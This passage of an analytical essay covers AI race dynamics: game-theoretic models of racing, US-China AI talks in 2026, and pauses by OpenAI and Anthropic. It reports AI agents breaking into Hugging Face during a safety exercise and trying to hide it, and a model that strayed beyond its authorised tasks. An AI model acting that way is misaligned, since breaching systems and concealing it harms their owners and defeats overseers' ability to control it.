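Adding teams usually raises the risk because each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by being careless. Reducing hostility between teams lowers the risk because each team minds less if a careful rival wins. The risk is also lower when winning depends more on skill, because teams then gain less by cutting corners.

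Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about rivals can make a race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's skill is public, two fully hostile teams that are close together push each other to cut corners, and the winner's safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.1 means a 90% chance of disaster. In this model, a spy would make the race safer by reporting that a rival was far behind, and more dangerous by reporting that it was close. This complicates the lesson of the missile gap, when better intelligence was reassuring.

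None of these percentages is a forecast. The model assumes that teams choose their safety level only once and that precautions always slow a project down.

### Capable laggards

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, studied a race between two states that learn about the technology over time. In each period, a state can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version that it understands well, or wait until it understands the technology better. A disaster harms both states, and both consider it worse than losing.

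If the two states are only moderately hostile, or if one is far behind, the laggard does not use a risky version unless it catches up. But if they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it gambles, because being careful would probably mean losing. In that situation the shared risk falls if the laggard draws level, so a government that works hard to keep a capable enemy slightly behind may be creating the most dangerous kind of rival.

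Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose a state will use a new system only if the chance of disaster is below 20%. While the chance is 25%, the state waits. If researchers reduce it to 15%, the state goes ahead, and the actual risk rises from zero to 15%. If they reduce it to 1%, the state still goes ahead, but the risk is small. This is a reason to want large improvements in safety, and to be wary of small ones that mainly make leaders more confident.

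### When losing control would ruin the winner too

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept racing supporters' beliefs that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a rival's nuclear deterrent, and that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves.

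If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to attack the data centres or chip factories before the project is finished. The racing state can avoid an attack only if its rival does not understand what is at stake, does not know about the project, or thinks it can still win. A rival that did not understand the stakes would not be racing, so there would be no need to race against it. Secrecy is unlikely to work for a project that needs so much equipment and electricity. And if the rival thinks it can still win, the race is so close that nobody has time to be careful. If the rival can steal the work by spying, the lead is worth little, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

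The military advantage also makes a loss of control worse, since a system that could defeat the world's armies could defeat the army of the country that built it. Katzke and Futerman think the advantage makes a loss of control more likely too. Rivals could keep up with slow progress or interrupt it, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump. The most likely source of such a jump is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Engineers would have very little time to work out how to control each new system. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge would have enormous power over their own country, although the project was meant to defend democracy.

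On this view the superpowers are in an assurance game, which Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma. Each would rather hold back if the other does. They illustrate the importance of trust with an example. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, leading to either a loss of control or Chinese domination. If the United States considers those outcomes equally bad, it will accept the 10% risk to avoid the 20% one. An agreement that reduced the 20% risk to below 10% would reverse the decision, even if the two countries trusted each other no more on anything else.

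Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, put numbers on a similar argument. Two states each choose whether to race, with a 15% risk of disaster if they win, or to pause until the technology is safe. A safe victory is worth 1. The important variable is the cost of a disaster, which can be much larger than 1. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with fairly little uncertainty about who would win, their formulas give these average scores:

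| Cost of disaster | Both pause | Only this state races | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 |

When the harm from a disaster is set at 1, each state does better by racing, whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At 3, each prefers to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. At 10, each prefers to pause even if the other races, because its own carelessness would add to the danger. These preferences change when the harm reaches about 1.6 and again at about 8.9. If the states are less sure that a sprint would bring victory, the first threshold falls to about 0.8.

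When states are unequal, the leader can end up pausing while the laggard races. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and a disaster carries a penalty of 2. The leader does better by pausing, since it will probably win anyway. The laggard does better by racing even when the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

The result depends heavily on what "pause" means. In this model, if both states pause, one of them still eventually builds superintelligence, and it is perfectly safe. A pause that removed only part of the danger would be less attractive. The model also leaves out the problem of checking whether a rival has paused. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. These facts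 don't affect the arithmetic, but they are a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

### Where the models really differ

The models that predict a race and those that allow restraint differ less than they appear to. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, hostility measures how bad a rival's victory is on a scale from one's own victory to disaster. If disaster gets worse, the scale gets longer, and the rival's victory is proportionally nearer to one's own. In the winner-takes-all example of Roussel and colleagues, raising the harm from disaster from 0 to 1 is therefore equivalent to halving the hostility, and raising it to 3 is equivalent to cutting the hostility to a quarter. Two governments that are equally terrified of losing control will therefore act as if they were less hostile to each other.

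So the disagreement is mostly about the facts.

| | Favours racing | Favours restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Losing control of AI | Little worse than losing to the rival | Much worse |
| The winner's advantage | Nearly total | Limited or temporary |
| Cutting corners | Saves a lot of time | Saves little |
| A sprint | Likely to succeed | May well fail |
| A broken promise | Hard to detect in time | Easy to detect |

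The last row covers whether a state can check that its rival is keeping an agreement. This differs from knowing how skilled the rival is, and that knowledge can make a close race worse.

In practice, the beliefs of the two countries' leaders matter most. Roussel and colleagues think that fear of losing control is growing. They cite open letters from researchers, polls in which most Americans support restrictions, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and Britain's international summit the same year. This is decent evidence about scientists and the public, but weaker evidence about the current American government, since President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

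### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Trump talks as if the winner of the AI race will take everything. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his insistence that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there (*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). In September 2026, when some heads of American AI companies called for slower development, he rejected the idea and said that a smart president was all the country needed to keep AI under control. He opposed new rules that might slow the technology, but said the authorities could step in when necessary, according to Arab48's *Washington and Beijing Open a Channel for "Superintelligence" Incidents* (2026, in Arabic).

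A commission that advises Congress on China had gone further in 2024, when it recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people. Katzke and Futerman noted at the time that this was not the dominant view in Washington, where most politicians wanted a general technological lead over China. A country can try to keep such a lead without racing to build superintelligence.

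American export controls don't fit the idea of an AI arms race very well. In 2022 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which was already spending heavily to make its own. Since then, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world would be unlikely to let its rival buy the equipment needed to win. Officials may think the sales keep China dependent on American suppliers, or they may value the revenue. Either way, they are treating AI more like an important industry than like the atomic bomb.

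There is less evidence about China's aims. Rendall and colleagues find that Beijing does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of those actors are companies that stand to benefit from the story.

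Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has announced a plan to develop superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan does not establish what the government wants, and executives like to sound ambitious. But companies are also doing most of the work in the United States, so if their plans count as evidence of a race, Alibaba's should count too. China's public silence is only weak evidence that it is not racing. The Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, and a government that wanted to catch up quietly would say much the same as China's does now.

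Less than two weeks after Trump rejected a slowdown, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. They could not agree on a name for the dialogue. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House text about a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a Chinese text about an "AI Dialogue". The Chinese foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Chinese officials have also stressed that people must stay in control of advanced systems.

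The incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes how nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide what they had done. If something similar happened to a Chinese hospital or power station, Beijing might take it for an American attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to share with each other. The White House text did not settle who would run the channel or what would count as an incident.

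On about 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China had begun their new dialogue on AI. They expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command of this technology", the Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of the subjects he listed would limit how fast either country develops AI.

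Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. By the reasoning of Stafford and colleagues, a hostile rival in that position is the one most tempted to gamble. It also has little reason to accept a freeze that would leave it permanently behind. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites one analysis that found the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance.

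Talks about testing methods could still make a later agreement easier. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about its permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It did so because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Rendall and colleagues suggest sharing methods for controlling AI for the same reason. Small improvements in control might make both governments bolder, as with the state that went ahead at 15%, but this seems less dangerous than a rival that does not know how to control its systems.

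By the preference test, the competition does not seem to have escaped control, at least at the level of governments. Trump says he wants to win and has rejected suggestions that he slow down. If he means it, the United States is following a policy that its president wants, though critics dislike it. Xi's private preference is unknown. The result of the exit test is less clear. An American president who imposed a slowdown alone would risk letting China catch up. How serious that would be depends on how long the American lead is and how much a country would gain by reaching superintelligence first.

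### Is AI a weapon at all?

Heather Roff, a scholar of military technology, has objected that talk of an arms race "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". The defence analyst Paul Scharre (2021) agrees with her in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*. He writes that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. Countries that industrialised early became much more powerful than those that didn't, but the spread of factories was not an arms race. Most of the benefits of AI will probably come from medicine, business and other civilian uses, and getting them a few years late is not equivalent to losing a war.

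Scharre also applied a test that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. Under this test, countries are in an arms race if rivalry drives at least two of them to increase military spending by more than 10% a year after inflation, compared with a normal 4 or 5%. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre thought this was far too little to count as an arms race.

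This part of his argument is weaker than the rest because Wallace's test is about growth, and the estimate gives only the level of spending in 2020. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending every year for two years, the total budget would have grown by only about two percentage points. The figure shows that AI wasn't straining the defence budget in 2020, but not how fast military AI was growing, and it is now six years old.

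Most scholars accept Scharre's main point. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found that scholars tend not to regard competition over AI as a whole as an arms race, though they accept that it could include one over military uses. Scharre accepts this too, but thinks "security dilemma" is a better description. He worries most about the speed of automated warfare. If one country's weapons make decisions faster than people can, its rival may feel it has to automate too, until commanders on both sides can no longer follow the fighting or stop it. Automated trading has caused similar sudden crashes on stock markets, but regulators there now halt trading when prices move too quickly, and no regulator could halt a battle between two armies.

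He also fears that armed forces will skip tests to get AI systems into service, as they have with other technology. The makers of the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous rotor condition that later caused a crash, killing 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so ordinary procurement pressures can have the effect that Armstrong and colleagues attribute to racing, even without a close rival.

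If AI resembles electricity, it is also harder to control by agreement. Katzke and Futerman may have been optimistic in believing that inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI. A commercial model that can break into another company's computers has military uses whether or not a defence ministry paid for it, and a company could use the same chips to train a better shopping assistant or a model that is more dangerous at hacking. In Jervis's terms, preparations for attack and defence look alike, and civilian work looks like both. Rendall and colleagues add that better methods will probably let people build powerful systems on ordinary hardware in the long run, which counting large data centres would not reveal.

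The strongest reply to Scharre is that using AI to do AI research could turn a lead that hardly matters into an enormous one within months. Suppose two countries both need four months to double the ability of their systems, and one starts four months earlier. If the pace never changes, the leader is always one doubling ahead, and the follower can see roughly what is coming. Now suppose each new system halves the time needed for the next doubling, from four months to two, then one, and so on. After seven and three-quarter months, the leader has completed five doublings and its systems are 32 times as capable as at the start, while the follower has not yet finished its first doubling.

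Nobody knows whether progress will behave like this. Experiments need computing power and time as well as ideas, and new inventions still have to be manufactured and procured. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, however, more than half thought there was at least an even chance that once AI outperformed people at most tasks, technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years. If progress does speed up that much, AI could be a general-purpose technology for most of its history and still have a short period in which being first matters a great deal. Engineers would also have the least time to check what they were building during that period. Scharre's argument is therefore a good reason not to race now, but it will not do much to reassure a government that expects a sudden jump later.

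### An "AGI gap"

Haydn Belfield warned that people working on AI could repeat the mistake he saw in the Manhattan Project and the missile gap. They would convince themselves that there was an "AGI gap", with a hostile power about to overtake them, and press their government to speed up development as much as possible.

Some current evidence fits this warning. American politicians and companies talk far more about a race to superintelligence than Chinese leaders do, and the companies know more about the technology than the officials they advise. Belief in a race could also cause one. Rendall and colleagues think China may not be racing now but could feel forced to start if it concludes that the Americans mean what they say. Unlike Khrushchev, who encouraged the missile scare by boasting, Chinese leaders have given Americans little public reason to think China is about to win.

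The rivalry itself is real, however. The United States and China have both spent heavily on chips and are developing military uses of AI, and China has companies that could become serious competitors for the lead. Scientists in 1942 were wrong about Germany's progress toward an atomic bomb, but those who later expected a Soviet hydrogen bomb were right. An American official can reasonably believe that China is a determined rival in AI and still doubt that it is sprinting for superintelligence. Ordinary rivalry may justify spending on research and keeping some military technology secret, but justifying a sprint that might end with nobody in control would require much better evidence.

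That evidence should be easier to get than it was in 1942. A government trying to reach superintelligence first would probably have to gather a large share of its best chips and researchers into a few projects and supply them with a lot of electricity. Satellites can find the buildings and the power lines, and customs records can show where many of the chips went. Finding out what the computers are doing would be much harder.

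## Can an AI developer slow down alone?

Private companies do most of the AI work that Washington and Beijing are discussing. In July 2026, some of their employees described the race in *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement with 1,171 signatures. They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could learn to understand or control it. They said every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for pacing AI development, which nobody has yet.

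### Who signed, and what they agreed on

Weapons scientists have often described their doubts in memoirs, long after the decisions were made. These signers were still developing AI, and some were leading the work, whereas nobody who ran the Manhattan Project signed Szilard's petition. The AI leaders who signed included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind.

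The signatories agreed only to ask for the option of slowing down, so an employee who would stop tomorrow could sign, and so could one who hopes nobody ever uses the option. Their personal comments varied. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" that people must coordinate to slow in order to survive. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote only of a "possible need" for coordination, though he wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Shengjia Zhao of Meta AI called for responsibility and thoughtfulness and did not mention slowing down.

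Schulman signed partly to establish common knowledge, so that people would know about one another's worries and know that the others knew too. Rotblat, by contrast, never told his colleagues at Los Alamos why he left. An engineer at Google who sees signatures from OpenAI and Anthropic has a little more reason to think that those companies would hold back if hers did, which is the belief that matters in an assurance game. But signing requires little sacrifice, and most of the signers do not decide what their companies train.

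On the preference test, this is good evidence about some senior researchers and weaker evidence about everyone else. Nobody has polled the companies' many thousands of other employees. Axios reported in November that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be released safely, and that some wanted to stop training new ones, according to a later Axios article reprinted by Ya Libnan (*AI leaders beg*, 2026). "Many" could mean dozens of people or thousands.

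### What a company loses by waiting

Customers can switch to a better model fairly easily, so a company that delays its next one risks losing revenue to a rival that doesn't. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to Amodei's figures in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company three months ahead would lose half its lead if it stopped for six weeks.

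Delays also set a developer back further than they used to. Anthropic invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was helping with the work. If so, by delaying six weeks now, the company would give up about as much progress as it would have by delaying twelve weeks then.

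Computing is another cost, because companies commit to paying for it years in advance. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft. A company that pauses training must still pay for its chips, but it can use them for other things. In September 2026, OpenAI was so short of capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. If a company that short of capacity paused training, it could free chips for paying customers, so it would lose more future revenue than present revenue.

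Investors expect that future revenue. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November and raised about $81 billion, the most any company has raised in a first offering. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was claiming a potential market of $30 trillion before the listing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may legally weigh its public purpose against shareholders' returns, and shareholders would find it hard to sue over a pause. But they can still sell their shares, and a lower share price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and to reward staff with shares.

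So far investors have not punished caution. Anthropic's shares had dipped below their offer price of $83 the week before Amodei announced a delay to its next model. On the day of the announcement they rose 15.9%, to $106.45. Many things can move a share price in one day, and this delay was short, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year without a new model.

A company that stopped for a year would probably lose some researchers, because they generally want to work with the best models and plenty of computing power. But a company can also lose people by going too fast. Researchers resigned, and former researchers issued public warnings, shortly before Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in September that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies.

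### What the companies held back in 2026

Anthropic's safety policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 the company dropped that pledge and said it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it was slowing down. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons. Agents built with OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, and early tests suggested that its next model, Astra, might reach the most dangerous level of hacking ability defined in its safety policy. OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety (Heath 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). About two weeks later, it began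 releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests.

In September OpenAI went further and paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it later called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Reuters reported the same month that OpenAI had shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its authorised tasks in internal tests.

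Anthropic took its main steps on 30 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). The company postponed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. It also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers for misuse.

| | What the company held back | For how long |
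|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training that prepares models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned training run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its classifiers improve |
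| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next models | At least six weeks, to January |
| Anthropic, from November | Use of a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training |

OpenAI's pauses followed an incident or a worrying test. Amodei said that no incident had caused Anthropic's delay to pretraining. If so, the delay was more clearly voluntary, since a company may need to stop after an accident anyway. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to security and alignment (making models behave as people intend), and was moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior researchers. Reassigning these people was a greater sacrifice than only publishing an essay would have been.

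Still, each company decided when its own pause would end. Anthropic's pause is only partial. Amodei acknowledged that smaller experiments were continuing and would make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

### Amodei's two essays

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had given two general reasons for slowing down. AI was advancing much faster because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a determined swarm of agents could do. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He thought a 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. With current models, he wrote, even an extra year or two of safety research could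 greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have, as banks sometimes do with their supervisors. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other developers to do the same. This makes its later promises easier to believe, because rivals would learn fairly quickly if it broke one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, slow detection made restraint harder to sustain.

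On 29 September Trump and the heads of several technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible board committee. None of these would limit how soon a company may train its next model. The accord is voluntary, and the government can't enforce it in court.

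By the end of November Congress had passed no new law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal one with five elements:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would report serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could block a dangerous release.
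- Evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor.
- The government could stop a company from training or deploying a model above certain levels of capability until safety had improved enough.

The waiting period aims at recursive self-improvement. Suppose a new model makes research twice as fast as the old one. During a 14-day wait, researchers use the old model and complete work that the new one would have let them finish in seven days, so they lose seven days. The same calculation gives these results for other cases:

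| Research speed with the new model | Lost to a 14-day wait | Lost to a 60-day wait | Lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 2 days | 10 days | 15 days |
| Twice as fast | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| Ten times as fast | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

The rule therefore slows a developer only a little while AI is a modest help with research, and much more if each new model speeds up research enormously. This is sensible when nobody knows how large the danger is. The rule also gives staff time to study a new model before it changes the next one. But someone has to decide which models count, and a company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements, each too minor to trigger it.

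Anthropic adopted a 14-day period for itself, although Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days for the industry. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, a Reuters report, attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors, but this is an inference. Amodei called the period an experiment and said it might grow. The gap is still the best available measure of how much less he will do alone than he thinks the industry should do together.

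### OpenAI's alternative

A few hours after the second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. They thought people might be unable to control a system they could no longer understand, even if it shared human values. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future.

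They suggested measuring capability by combining perplexity with other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the correct next word a 10% chance on average, its perplexity is 10, as though it were choosing among ten equally likely words. The average is geometric, so chances of 50% and 2% also give a perplexity of 10.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI has promised to publish its figures, but it calculates them with internal code, so outsiders cannot check them. This makes the figures harder to verify than battleship construction in the 1920s, which naval attachés could watch.

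OpenAI did not specify who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that cheated. Its plan relies on agreement between companies, while Amodei wants a law. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law," he wrote.

### How much time can one company buy?

One company can slow itself down, as events in 2026 showed, but slowing the whole frontier is much harder. Suppose the leading company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and the two otherwise advance at the same pace.

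| The leader stops for | The best available model is delayed by | The leader's position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | Six weeks | Six weeks ahead |
| Three months | Three months | Level |
| Six months | Three months | Three months behind |
| A year | Three months | Nine months behind |

A leader that stops alone delays the industry only until its rival catches up, however long it stops. A company in second place delays nothing by stopping alone. Similarly, in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team racing a close and hostile rival can take only as much care as its lead allows. This logic also makes sense of Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause even if it had no significant lead. By keeping the old promise, the company would have lost its position without slowing the industry much.

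If all the American companies stopped together, they could delay progress at the frontier until the best Chinese models caught up. Amodei estimates that this usually takes six to twelve months at most, but he wants a delay of a year or two. His plan therefore needs either China's agreement or a longer American lead, which may be why he also wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips.

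The calculation is probably too pessimistic. Rivals learn from the leader's products and published research, so they may also slow down when the leader stops. The table also leaves out that a pause can persuade others to follow. But nothing in 2026 suggests that either effect is large. The day before Amodei announced the delay, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

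The result of the exit test depends on what a member wants. An executive who wants a few more weeks to secure a model can take them and survive the consequences. But one who wants the whole industry to take an extra year can't achieve that by stopping alone, and rivals will inflict most of the damage from trying.

The persistence test is whether companies keep building AI after their reasons for building it disappear. It can hardly be applied yet, because most of those reasons remain. Customers still want better models, and Amodei still believes that AI will cure diseases and that democracies must not let authoritarian states build it first.

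### Why rivals can't simply agree

Companies that want to slow down together could sign a contract, but American law has restricted such contracts since the Sherman Act of 1890. Any company may decide alone to delay a product. If competitors agree to delay theirs, customers lose the benefit of competition, and a court may treat the agreement much like price-fixing. The companies could have to pay three times the damage they caused, and executives can go to prison in serious cases.

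Good intentions are a weak defence in American antitrust law. An engineers' society banned its members from competing for work on price, arguing that cheap engineering would make buildings unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected that argument, because Congress had chosen competition and judges could not make exceptions where competition seemed dangerous. There are reasons to be suspicious of agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

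Other kinds of cooperation are much safer legally. Companies can usually share security research and testing methods, and they can lobby together for a law that binds them all. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the government can also sponsor some voluntary agreements between companies and give the companies a defence against competition suits. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support.

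*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption from competition law "a ruse". Hanley and Rao are right to be wary of a broad exemption. If every company has to stop, the leader keeps its lead. Companies that are allowed to discuss training schedules could also easily start discussing prices. A law with public thresholds and independent tests would carry less of that risk, because the companies would not be writing the limits.

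### Caution that also pays

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $60 billion in sales can easily pay it, but a startup with $20 million in sales will close. Sacks is most concerned about businesses that adapt small models for their own use. His objection is strong if the rules cover those businesses, but Amodei's proposals apply to frontier models, which few startups could afford to train.

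Karpf similarly objects to letting the company that is winning the race decide its pace. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, and concludes that the industry should not regulate itself. The timing of Amodei's essays adds to the suspicion of self-interest. The first came two months before Anthropic's listing, and the second less than two weeks after it. A reputation for caution could help to sell shares, and the shares rose.

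But Amodei's proposals would expose Anthropic to more lawsuits and more regulators, which a company looking for protection would normally try to avoid. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they have followed the new law. Anthropic's listing also doesn't explain why employees of Google, Meta and OpenAI signed a statement in July. Self-interest may well have influenced the timing and the details, as it may have for the Admiralty in 1909, but the concern can still be sincere.

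Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which responsible practices spread because they bring a company staff and customers. When recruits join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for a company in the lead, but that staying in the lead speeds up everyone else.

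In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is then running two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead other companies about what attracts staff. The evidence for a race to the top is strongest for fairly undemanding practices. The White House accord endorsed something like Anthropic's outside evaluators within three weeks of the first essay. No rival is known to have matched Anthropic's waiting period, although the waiting period was only days old at the beginning of December.

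The simplest evidence of a real coordination problem is the uncertainty that companies describe about one another. OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. It wants shared standards so that companies can be careful without being "at a competitive disadvantage", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. A company that only wanted to win would gain little from admitting inspectors or publishing figures that help its competitors. Both steps make sense for a company that thinks its rivals might hold back if they could see it holding back. They do not show that the company would keep holding back if its rivals did not.

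Some critics think the executives could simply stop. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically wishes there were someone who could do something about it. The criticism is partly fair, because Altman and Amodei have the authority to stop their own companies' training, and both used some of that authority in 2026. Amodei doesn't claim that competition is his only reason to continue. He calls a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. Altman and Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

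So both men want to continue, but more slowly, and would like their competitors to slow down too. On the preference test, they object to the speed of the race but approve of much of the rest. It is unclear how much they would sacrifice to slow it. No company is known to have lost its place in the race because of a pause in 2026, so nobody has yet seen what either man would do if making a model safe took longer than his lead allowed.

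## Does government business give AI companies the incentives of arms makers?

An arms maker has to compete with rivals and satisfy investors, and it also has to satisfy a government that buys most of what it makes. Eisenhower worried about the influence that grows out of that relationship with government. In *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier (2024) warned that AI companies were forming a similar one. He was responding to a memorandum in which President Biden told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt the most capable AI models quickly. Only a few companies could afford to build such models, so Frazier expected those companies to gain power that voters could not check. He compared them to Boeing, one of only three companies competing to launch American national security satellites. Congress was having to consider what to do if Boeing went bankrupt.

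Two years later, his comparison fits some AI companies much better than others.

### How much of the money comes from the government?

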